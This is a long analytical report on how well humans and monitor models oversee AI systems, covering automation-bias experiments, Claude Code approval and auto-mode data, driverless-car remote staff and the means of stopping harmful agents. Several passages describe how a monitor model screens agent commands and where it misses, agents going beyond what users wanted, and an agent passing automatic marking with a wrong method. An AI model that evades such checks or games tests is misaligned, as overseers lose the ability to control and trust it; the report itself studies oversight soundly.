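Medical experiments have found larger effects, but they usually can't separate deference from a failure to notice errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46%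 among very experienced ones.

Doctors may defer to an AI's advice even when consulting it is optional. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six fictional patients and could choose to look at ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the group with error-free advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

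The trial had no group without AI, so part of that difference may come from losing good advice rather than from following bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports an experiment that fills this gap, in which wrong AI advice reduced the accuracy of 223 health professionals to significantly below their baseline.

### Overriding good advice

Supervisors can also do harm by intervening. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany, in an experiment that Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers first had 528 members of the public do sums and decide how much of a loan to repay. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of these "applicants" and chose whom to hire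 or lend to. The researchers paid each professional according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

One group had no AI, another had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Even when an AI's output clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either AI, and the groups with AI earned no more than the group without it. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the problem was aversion to algorithms, not automation bias.

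The advice still influenced them. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed their preference for women but not for Germans, while the generic AI led them to discriminate against women and Italians. The professionals ignored much of what was useful in the predictions but still absorbed some of the bias, so telling them to trust the AI less would not have fixed both problems.

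Doctors also fail to benefit from good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared doctors who had a language model with doctors who had only conventional resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the trial had 50 doctors, and those with the model scored 76% while those without it scored 74%, a difference that was not significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Some of the doctors may never have seen its best answers, because they weren't used to writing instructions for it.

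### Running out of time

Some reviewers would catch and correct errors if they had time to look. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes University of Michigan professor Ben Green as saying that overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, some of whom said they checked less when they were in a hurry.

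The programmers who fixed a silent defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, while those who missed one spent 5.8. The longer time includes repairing the code, so the difference doesn't prove that five more minutes would have helped the others. Dissanayake and colleagues would have had to assign different time limits at random to test that. But the insurer's handlers have three minutes for each claim, and no training course or warning label could substitute for giving them fewer claims or more colleagues.

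### Why approving everything looks accurate

Rare errors are harder to catch than common ones, because people who rarely see a target become more inclined to answer "no". Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of blood, without AI. Students missed 51% of the cancerous cells when only 10% of the images showed one, and a smaller share when such cells were more common.

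When errors are rare, it is also hard to identify a bad reviewer. Suppose two handlers at the insurer each review 1,000 refusals by the agent, ten of which are wrong. One approves every refusal, while the other reads each file, catches four of the ten errors and mistakenly overturns 2% of the correct refusals.

| | Approves everything | Reads each file |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong refusals caught | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
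| Correct refusals overturned | 0 of 990 | 20 of 990 |
| Final decisions that are right | 990 (99%) | 974 (97.4%) |

The handler who does nothing has the highest accuracy. An auditor who rechecked 100 of that handler's approvals would also have more than a one-in-three chance of finding no errors. The insurer needs to know the share of wrong refusals each handler catches and the share of correct refusals each overturns.

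Even then, the better choice depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The careful handler makes 20 unnecessary payments to correct four wrong refusals. Leaving aside the handler's wages, that is worthwhile only if a wrong refusal is more than five times as bad as an unnecessary payment. It might well be for a customer who can't afford to replace a laptop, though the insurer's finance department may disagree.

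### Explanations, pauses and judging first

Explanations often do little to stop an overseer from trusting a system too much, though they are the most obvious remedy. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out from scratch. A link to the exact line of the policy would be a more useful explanation from the insurer's agent than three fluent paragraphs of reasons.

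Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues redesigned their agent's display to list the requirements of the task and the assumptions the agent had made. In a test with 12 people, participants found errors faster with the new display, but their accuracy barely improved. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right.

Researchers have had more success with steps that stop people from accepting an answer immediately, such as making them commit to a judgement first. *AI Watchdog* reports that, in one-off decisions, such steps reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But three of them failed in a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that users often found the most effective steps frustrating.

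A short delay is the least demanding version. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people who said they trusted the AI highly had to wait ten seconds after seeing its recommendation before they could decide. This reduced over-reliance and made their final decisions more accurate. For a handler with 150 drafts a day, a ten-second pause on each would add up to 25 minutes a day. The insurer would still have to check that handlers used the pause to look at the receipts.

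Judging before seeing the AI's answer is more burdensome. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 American doctors diagnose fictional patients using a customised version of GPT-4.

| | Average score | Time per case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor without AI | 75% | Not compared |
| Doctor judges first, then sees the AI's answer | 82% | 688 seconds |
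| Doctor sees the AI's answer first | 85% | 631 seconds |

The three-point difference between the two orders was not significant, and neither was the difference in time. But doctors who saw the AI's answer first did about nine points better on the final diagnosis and next steps, the opposite of what would be expected if the remedy worked. This may be because the doctors' opinions influenced the AI's answers. When the doctor went first, the AI's supposedly independent list included all of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A system that asks for the reviewer's opinion should therefore hide it from the AI.

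The trial doesn't settle whether judging first helps people to catch errors, because the researchers didn't plant any wrong advice. If handlers have to assess every claim before opening the draft, the draft also saves them little time. Doing this for only a sample of claims would take less time.

### Training, warnings and a second opinion

The 44 doctors in Pakistan had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, and the wrong advice still lowered their scores. The course was not enough, though without an untrained group the study doesn't show how much it helped. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found in 2000 that training people about automation bias made them less likely to obey wrong instructions but no less likely to miss events the computer hadn't announced, which suggests that training reduces deference more than inattention.

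A warning about a particular case can be more effective. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one with 72 doctors trained in using AI. Every doctor could consult ChatGPT about six fictional patients, and its advice was seriously wrong for three of them. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

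Reading a traffic light takes almost no time. But the other models were checking for errors that researchers had inserted on purpose. Different models may overlook the same errors, in which case the light would be green for exactly the mistakes a doctor most needs to catch.

Adding a second human reviewer doubles the reviewing time, and the result depends heavily on whether either reviewer can overturn a decision alone or both must agree. Suppose two handlers each catch 40% of wrong refusals, independently of each other. Together they catch 64% if either can send a refusal back, but only 16% if both must agree. Letting either handler send a refusal back also raises the number of correct refusals overturned from 20 to about 39 in every 990.

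Reviewers tend to miss the same things, so their errors are not independent. In the programming experiment, people fixed between 8% and 75% of the silent defects, depending on the task. A second programmer would add little on the hardest tasks. In Epping and colleagues' data, a majority vote among seven students raised the miss rate for the rarest cells, because the typical student was wrong about them more often than right. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss unannounced events and to follow wrong instructions.

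A second reviewer is more useful if they check in a different way from the first. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments that a scientist ran with a team of AI agents. The agents often found faults through code and logs, while the scientist checked whether the results made physical sense. In 8% to 18% of all corrections, the scientist caught errors that others had introduced. The agents also corrected the scientist, for example when the scientist said no data had arrived but the files were already on the disk.

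Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer automation errors when they expected to answer for their own accuracy or overall performance. But when several people share accountability, each may assume that another has done the check, and the result for two-person crews gives little reason to expect that sharing it would help.

### Planting errors on purpose

Airports test their baggage screeners by showing them images of weapons that are not in the bags. An organisation can test its overseers in a similar way. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. Experts flagged 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments, figures that a study of confidence or approval rates could not have produced.

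For every 1,000 real refusals, the insurer could add 100 that it knows are wrong. This would increase reviewing time by a tenth and measure each handler's catch rate on the planted cases to within about ten percentage points. Staff would have to remove the planted refusals before any letters went out.

Planted cases may also improve performance if reviewers learn how they did. Epping and colleagues ran a second experiment with 290 people on a commercial platform for labelling medical images. A fifth of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. People also received test images with feedback. When half of the test images showed cancerous cells instead of a fifth, people missed fewer of the cancerous cells in the unlabelled images but raised more false alarms. The programmers also improved after feedback, from fixing 28% of silent defects in the first round to 51% in the second, though practice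 may explain some of that.

Any boost in alertness from seeing a failure may be brief. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only one of 11 when a correctly completed task came in between. The samples are small, but they suggest that planting one error a month would measure reviewers' attention without doing much to sustain it.

### Green's case against relying on overseers

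Many governments allow an agency to use a risky algorithm on condition that a person can override it. Green (2021) argues that such policies can do harm because people generally can't provide the oversight required. The promise of oversight then makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable without fixing it, and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the results. Without the overseer, the agency would have had to show that the algorithm was good enough to use alone.

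Green proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that its form of oversight works. The public could then review that justification, and the agency would need democratic approval before going ahead. ZEW (2023), a German economic research institute, similarly recommended testing human oversight and not relying on it where it fails to prevent harm or makes harm worse.

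The best defence of human oversight is that these experiments mostly show the failures of bad oversight. An overseer who catches 39% of errors is better than none, as long as the organisation doesn't act as if the overseer catches them all. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) accept in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that poor designs create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. They argue that oversight can work if people have the knowledge, time and power to intervene, and if others look for patterns across many cases. *Better together* adds that human oversight can serve accountability and empathy as well as accuracy.

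A person and an AI also sometimes do better together than either does alone. In a 2024 review of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that pairs did worse on average than the better partner alone, but tended to do better than either alone when the person was the stronger partner. In one bird-identification task, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. In a task about fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the pair 69%, so adding a human check gave worse results than using the AI alone.

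This reply shows that oversight can work, but it doesn't refute Green's proposal. Whether a reviewer improves on the system depends on the job, and an organisation can only find out by testing. As AI systems improve, people will outperform them at fewer tasks, so a test from two years ago may no longer apply. Green's demand for evidence before deployment is therefore reasonable even to someone more optimistic about overseers.

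### Pressures that laboratories cannot recreate

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks. Their catch rates could overstate or understate how many errors people catch in real work. Experimenters plant far more errors than most working systems make, and participants may suspect a test, so they are probably more alert than they would be at work. On the other hand, a doctor has more reason to be careful with a real patient than with a fictional one. The experiments also last only hours, so they can't show how a handler's skills change over two years.

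These experiments are least informative about stopping a system. None of the participants who approved a wrong answer was protecting a bonus, and none had to tell a manager that a product launch would be late. In the hiring and lending experiment, the professionals earned about five euros each. When the researchers later interviewed 13 of them, they saw their role as representing their employer and did not say they were willing to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. Interviews with 13 volunteers can't establish how common this is, but they suggest that some errors survive because correcting them would be unwelcome.

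A university could pay participants for speed and fine them for false alarms, but it couldn't put their careers at risk. An organisation can get closer to real conditions by running unannounced drills, such as sending the insurer's deputy manager a realistic alert about wrongful refusals on a busy evening. The drill would show whether the deputy stops the agent while believing that 1,700 customers will have to wait. To be fair to staff, the insurer would probably have to promise not to penalise anyone for a mistaken stop. It would have to keep that promise in real emergencies as well, or the drill would only show how managers act when they have a protection they normally lack.

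## Measurements of supervision in working deployments

People who supervise automated systems at work face pressures that experiments leave out, and their tools often record what they do. Some of the largest records come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. According to Anthropic, users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for permission by default before running a command or changing a file.

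### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Anthropic doesn't say whether it calculated both figures the same way, so the difference may not be a real rise.

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests may be harmless. A more revealing figure is that the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for whole tasks. Some probably just preferred a different approach, but they had at least read the plan. A plan comes once per task and in ordinary language, whereas permission requests can come dozens of times a day as lines of code.

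By June 2026, half of the users who ran Claude Code from the command line had also written a rule that let some commands run without asking them. Many of these rules covered any program in a language such as Python, which amounts to permitting nearly everything, because a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission requests turned off. The 97% figure therefore covers only the requests that users still saw.

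### More freedom and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, on about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn is the stretch of work between an instruction and the agent's next stop.

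Anthropic's interpretation is that people learn to stop approving every step and instead watch the work as a whole, stepping in when it goes wrong. This makes sense for software, because a programmer can test the result and usually undo it.

Experienced users may instead have mostly stopped looking, and interrupt only when a problem is too obvious to miss. The Decoder was less impressed by the same data, and wrote that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Users may also interrupt more without being any more watchful than before. A user who approves each step can stop a bad one by refusing it. Once approval requests are off, the same user has to interrupt instead, so some of the increase may be interruptions replacing refusals.

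Many interruptions are unrelated to catching errors. Users interrupted to correct the agent or supply missing technical information in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they correct the agent on about 3% of turns. They may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. And people who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start, rather than learning to trust it through experience.

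Counting interruptions can't settle this, because good supervision could make the number go either way. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. They may have intervened less simply because there was less to fix. Other measurements would separate the two explanations better:

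| Measurement | If experienced users supervise selectively | If they have stopped looking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of harmful actions that the user stops | Holds steady or rises with experience | Falls with experience |
| Which actions they interrupt | Mostly risky ones | Mostly ones that produce an error message |
| Time from a wrong step to the interruption | Short, even when nothing looks broken | Long, until something visibly fails |

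Anthropic would need to follow the same people from their tenth session to their 750th and compare similar tasks. For the top row, it could plant harmful commands that the software would block regardless of what the user does.

### A second model in place of the prompts

In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode", in which software handles most approvals, the default on its individual and team plans. The agent can read files and edit the project without a check. A separate AI model examines riskier commands, first with a quick yes or no, then with slower reasoning if the first check raises a concern. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve a command. When a command is blocked, the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, permission requests go to the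 user again.

To compare the automated check with people, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while the check blocked it in 937 (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

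Using both, with a person as a backstop for the software, would have added very little in this study. The automated check missed 116 commands, and the testers refused six of those. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the software's, they would have refused about 16.

The testers were working in a test environment on code that wasn't theirs, so a programmer protecting a real project might do better. Anthropic also designed the comparison and sells the product. Its results were less favourable in an earlier test on real cases, where the check missed 17% (about nine) of 52 occasions when an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

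Anthropic also looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

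There is a case for requiring human approval only for irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. This estimate is rough because a model made it from limited context. If it is about right, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would ask for approval about four times, and a person could reasonably be expected to read that many requests.

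### Reviewing finished work

AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, and people there and elsewhere increasingly review finished changes instead of individual commands. Anthropic reports that at Nuro, a self-driving company, research agents work overnight and leave completed changes for engineers to review in the morning. It also reports that business users in auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. If those changes are as long and difficult as before and the team doesn't add review time, reviewers have a fifth less time for each one.

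Reviewers also have to decide what to check, because a faulty procedure can produce a correct result. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, describes a computational biology laboratory where scientists test AI agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. Instead, it used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the answer passed the automatic marking. The lead researcher called it "numerically right but methodologically wrong", and the team discovered the error only by going through the agent's steps.

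The insurer could have the same problem. If its agent refuses claims from certain postcodes, some of those claims will be invalid anyway, and an auditor who checks only the decision will mark those refusals correct.

Checking the steps an AI system took to reach an answer takes time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, containing 7,230 words, to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Someone reading at 240 words a minute would need half an hour to check one line of output.

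A well-chosen check during the work can be much quicker. In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was moving. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. If they don't, a biologist can see at a glance that something has already gone wrong. But the plot doesn't catch every error. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that overlooks this can attach every label to the wrong video frame while the plot still looks fine. The case is also only indirect evidence about live supervision, because the team examines its agents' work after each run instead of watching them continuously.

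The scientists could also steer the agent by giving it more instructions at the start. In one small trial, it did slightly worse with a brief prompt, but a detailed prompt cost more to run. The team worried that detailed prompts were a kind of cheating, because they gave away the method the test was supposed to measure. Ordinary deployers don't have that worry and should give the agent all the help they can. But someone with expertise has to write the instructions, which takes some of the time the agent was meant to save.

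Passi and Singh studied people whose job was to find faults in agents, but don't report how often each fault occurred. Their cases show what a reviewer would have to look at, though a reviewer with less time or expertise would presumably find fewer faults.

### 1.2 seconds per denial

For *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, the news organisation ProPublica (2023) obtained internal records of Cigna, a large American health insurer. Over two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, compared with the three minutes that handlers get in the claims example.

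Cigna used software to check whether a patient's tests and treatments were ones it considered acceptable for the diagnosis. The software sent mismatches to a doctor, who could sign off denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said that signing off 50 took ten seconds. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 15,000 hours at three minutes each.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said the system speeds up payment for routine procedures by automatically approving claims with the right codes. It also said nobody is denied care, because the reviews happen after treatment.

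This defence is partly fair, because software can check whether two codes match and a doctor may have nothing to add. But then the doctor's signature isn't a medical review, and Cigna shouldn't rely on it as one. Patients who have already had the treatment can still be billed for it. ProPublica also reported an internal estimate that only 5% of people would appeal against such a denial, so Cigna would never receive complaints about most mistakes.

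The records don't show how many of the denials were wrong. Time per decision measures effort, and a quick decision can be correct. But an organisation can collect these times at almost no cost, and 1.2 seconds is too short for anyone to read a medical file. The insurer with the claims agent could set a minimum plausible reading time and investigate whenever a handler's average falls below it.

### Pilots who land when the rule says to abort

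Cigna's doctors may never have looked at the cases they signed. Airline pilots do monitor their landing approaches, but they usually don't follow the rule to abandon an unstable one, even though they know it. An approach is unstable if, below a set height, the aircraft is too fast, too high or not properly set up for landing. Airlines generally tell crews to abort such a landing, climb away and try again, which pilots call a go-around.

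The Flight Safety Foundation, an independent safety organisation, published the final report of its *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* in 2017. The report found that 3.5% to 4% of approaches were unstable, and that crews continued 97% of these to a landing. At those rates, up to 4,000 of every 100,000 approaches would be unstable, and crews would go around on about 120 of those.

These crews had training, instruments, a written rule and undisputed authority to stop, which is almost everything that a supervisor of an AI agent might lack. However, most unstable approaches end in a normal landing, so pilots learn from experience that the rule is too strict. A go-around also uses fuel and delays passengers, and according to the foundation, about one in ten go-arounds had a potentially hazardous outcome. Some crews who continued may therefore have made a reasonable choice.

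Even so, a rule that people ignore 97% of the time protects an airline much less than its manual suggests. The foundation found that many pilots thought the criteria unrealistic and that managers did little about violations. It recommended more realistic criteria, which airlines would then have to enforce.

Any organisation can copy this measurement, although the comparison with AI has limits because a pilot has seconds to decide and is on board the aircraft. Airlines know the 97% figure because flight recorders capture the unstable approaches as well as the go-arounds. Suppose the insurer tells the claims manager to suspend automatic refusals whenever customers successfully challenge more than 5% of them in a week. It should record every week this happens and whether the manager acted. If it records only the suspensions, a year without any could mean that the agent worked well or that nobody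 dared to stop it.

### How many people a queue needs

Even attentive supervisors can't help if too many requests reach them at once. Suppose a remote team gets 600 requests an hour, and each takes an average of one minute. Ten people would be fully busy, while twelve could handle up to 720 requests an hour. If requests arrive at random and some take longer than others, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 13 seconds with twelve people.

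If a shared fault triples demand to 1,800 requests an hour, the twelve people still handle only 720, so the backlog grows by 1,080 an hour. After the first hour, a new request has 1,080 others ahead of it and will wait 90 minutes. If the fault ends then and demand drops back to 600, the team can clear only 120 old requests an hour, so it needs nine more hours to catch up.

| Staff | Backlog after a one-hour fault | Time to clear it afterwards | Spare time in an ordinary hour |
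| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 1,080 requests | 9 hours | 17% |
| 20 | 600 requests | 1 hour | 50% |
| 30 | None | None | 67% |

Few organisations would pay 30 people to spend two-thirds of their time waiting for a rare fault. They can keep a smaller team if they can reduce demand quickly, for example by pausing new work, or if the system can wait safely until someone is free.

A team also has fewer people working at any moment than its headcount suggests. In February 2026, the US senator Edward Markey asked seven driverless-vehicle companies about their remote staff. May Mobility's letter in reply describes a shift from 9:45 to 6:00 with 80 minutes of breaks, which are sensible because tired people miss things. On this schedule, a team of twelve has only about ten people at their desks at any moment, just enough to handle the 600 requests.

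### One remote worker for 43 cars

The best-known ratio comes from Waymo, which said in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one person for every 43 cars. None of the other six companies gave comparable numbers in the letters that Markey published. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* contrasts this with China, where it says regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles before loosening the rule.

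Human Progress is right that the ratio shows the cars mostly drive themselves, because 70 people could not be steering 3,000 cars. But the ratio doesn't show whether 70 people are enough. That depends on how often requests for help come in, how long each one takes and how many arrive at once. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, all seven companies refused to say how often their remote staff intervene. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that the companies differed in response times and in the qualifications they required.

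The average number of cars per person does not show whether requests for help are spread out or arrive together. Suppose 70 people support 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars each. If each car asks one question an hour at a random time, and each question takes a minute to answer, 50 people are busy on average and the 70 can cope. If a power cut makes 800 of the cars ask at once, the last one waits more than 11 minutes, even if all 70 people are free and no other cars need help. In the San Francisco blackout, the cars that needed help were all in one city and had the same problem.

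The length of each request matters just as much. Waymo says in its letter that an answer usually takes seconds and that the cars resolve most questions before anyone replies. If each request took 15 seconds, the last of the 800 cars would wait less than three minutes. But staff may take longer over an unfamiliar situation, and cars may ask again at the next dark junction. Only Waymo's event response team, based entirely in the United States, handles the most complex cases, such as collisions. Waymo doesn't say there how many of the 70 staff are on this team, though in an emergency that number could matter more than the total.

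Faster answers can also be less accurate. A Waymo car passed a stopped school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote worker gave the car wrong information, according to Markey's office, citing an NTSB investigation. The companies had all said their vehicles would reject unsafe advice. Waymo assesses its remote staff on both correctness and handling time, and during a surge in requests they will face the hardest questions when they are under the most pressure to answer quickly.

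Two other companies described their plans for when remote staff are busy or don't respond. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks must stay safe if a remote specialist doesn't answer, for instance by pulling off the motorway. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, said it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, brings in more people, moves requests to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. Only the last measure reduces demand for remote help, and it works slowly because cars already on the road may still need help. Neither company published figures on how its plan performs in a surge in requests.

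### Whether anyone can stop a single agent

Supervisors of office agents may have no usable stop button. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 prominent agents and found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them. Four others had no documented way, although they can run without supervision: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, the only choices were to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment.

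Staufer and colleagues relied on documents and didn't test the products, so some of the four may have a stop control that the documentation leaves out. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The index covers products up to the end of 2025, and companies may have added controls since. Still, a customer choosing an agent has to rely on much the same documents, and its staff would struggle to use a stop control that they couldn't find in the manual.

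A supervisor also needs to see that something is wrong to know when to stop an agent. For 12 of the 30 agents, the index found no monitoring of use, or only a notice when the user reached a usage limit. Passi and Singh argue that pause buttons help only if users can tell what the agent has done and when to stop it.

Large companies may not know who should stop an AI agent. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten specialists in AI governance and surveyed 370 executives. Some companies had let employees without technical training create thousands of agents, many with no clear owner. One specialist asked about agents that call other agents, "Where's the kill switch in the chain?" Another, in healthcare, worried that an employee with access to patient records could create an agent and share it with a colleague who had no such access. Because the agent would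 run with its creator's permissions, the colleague could get the records through it.

About 80% of the executives rated automatic blocks on agents that break company policy as critical or highly critical. These answers measure what executives say they want, and neither the survey nor the interviews counted how often the feared failures happen. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells software for governing AI, so they have a commercial interest in the problem. Their most basic recommendation, that a company keep a list of its agents with an owner for each, is still sound and doesn't require any particular product.

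The insurer has only one kind of claims agent and knows who owns it, but it could still face the limits that Staufer and colleagues found. If its platform can only stop every agent in the company at once, a manager who wants to halt doubtful refusals must also halt payments and fraud checks, and would therefore have a strong reason to wait until morning.

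## Who stops harmful AI systems and what the law requires

A stop control only helps if someone uses it. A man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026. His shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. People walked past a marked stop button for more than twenty minutes without pressing it. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and the man died ten days later.

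Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, uses this case to argue that stopping a machine depends on more than the button. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, asks four questions about any arrangement for stopping something:

- What can be stopped, how quickly, and with what side effects? (technical affordances)
- Who may stop it, and over whose objection? (interruption authority)
- What evidence justifies stopping it? (epistemic triggers)
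- Whose knowledge counts in making or challenging that decision? (epistemic standing)

An escalator is easy to stop because the button works, anyone may press it, a trapped person is reason enough, and no expertise is needed. Other machines are harder to stop. Halting a chemical process abruptly can cause the leak that operators want to prevent, and halting one train affects the trains behind it.

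An AI agent is harder still, because several companies may each control part of it. Perez lists six places where someone could intervene.

| Where to intervene | Who usually controls it | What may continue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's output | The model's provider | Instructions that the model has already issued |
| The agent's access to tools | The deployer | The agent may retry or use a different tool |
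| The server running the agent's program | The deployer or a cloud company | Someone may start the program on another server |
| The servers running the model | The model's provider | The agent's program, with its requests already sent |
| The processors | The chip maker or a regulator | Chips already in use, since export controls cover buying them and not running them |
| The electricity supply | A utility or data centre | Effects on other systems; the power cut may also destroy the logs |

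The insurer with the claims agent controls the agent's tools and perhaps the server its program runs on, so it can stop new payments. However, no intervention at any of the six places can recall a refusal letter that has already been sent.

### How often somebody stopped the system

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, to find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. The database held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. Perez developed his coding rules on 80 of them, then had two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400 independently. He settled their disagreements himself or by rules he had registered in advance. He then excluded 187 of the 1,400 because AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

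| What happened | Incidents |
| --- | --- |
| No stop: one was available but nobody used it | 340 |
| No stop: the means existed, but nobody had the authority to use them or require their use | 506 |
| No stop: the technology to stop the system did not exist | 126 |
| A private organisation stopped it, usually by withdrawing it | 76 |
| A regulator or government stopped it | 58 |
| A court stopped it | 41 |
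| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 |
| A technical cutoff inside the system stopped it | 32 |

Nobody stopped the system in 972 incidents (80%). In the 241 where somebody did, an institution usually made the decision. For example, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day of its first racist posts, and a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro. Only 13% of the stops were technical cutoffs, the closest thing to a kill switch.

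Perez describes authority as missing when nobody could make a company switch off its AI system. In many of the 506 incidents with missing authority, the company could presumably have chosen to switch it off.

For agentic systems the pattern reversed. Of the 35 agentic incidents in which a stop was possible but absent, 30 lacked the technology to stop the system and only five lacked the authority. But Perez's definition of "agentic" includes driverless cars and patrolling robots, which account for 23 of the 30. Only six were software agents, so the reversal mostly reflects vehicles and robots and is weak evidence about an agent that handles insurance claims.

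Agentic systems were also more likely to be stopped at all (32%, compared with 18% for systems with no autonomy). Perez doesn't know why. One possibility is that many of them were driverless cars, whose regulators can suspend a permit, as California did with Cruise.

### What the counts can support

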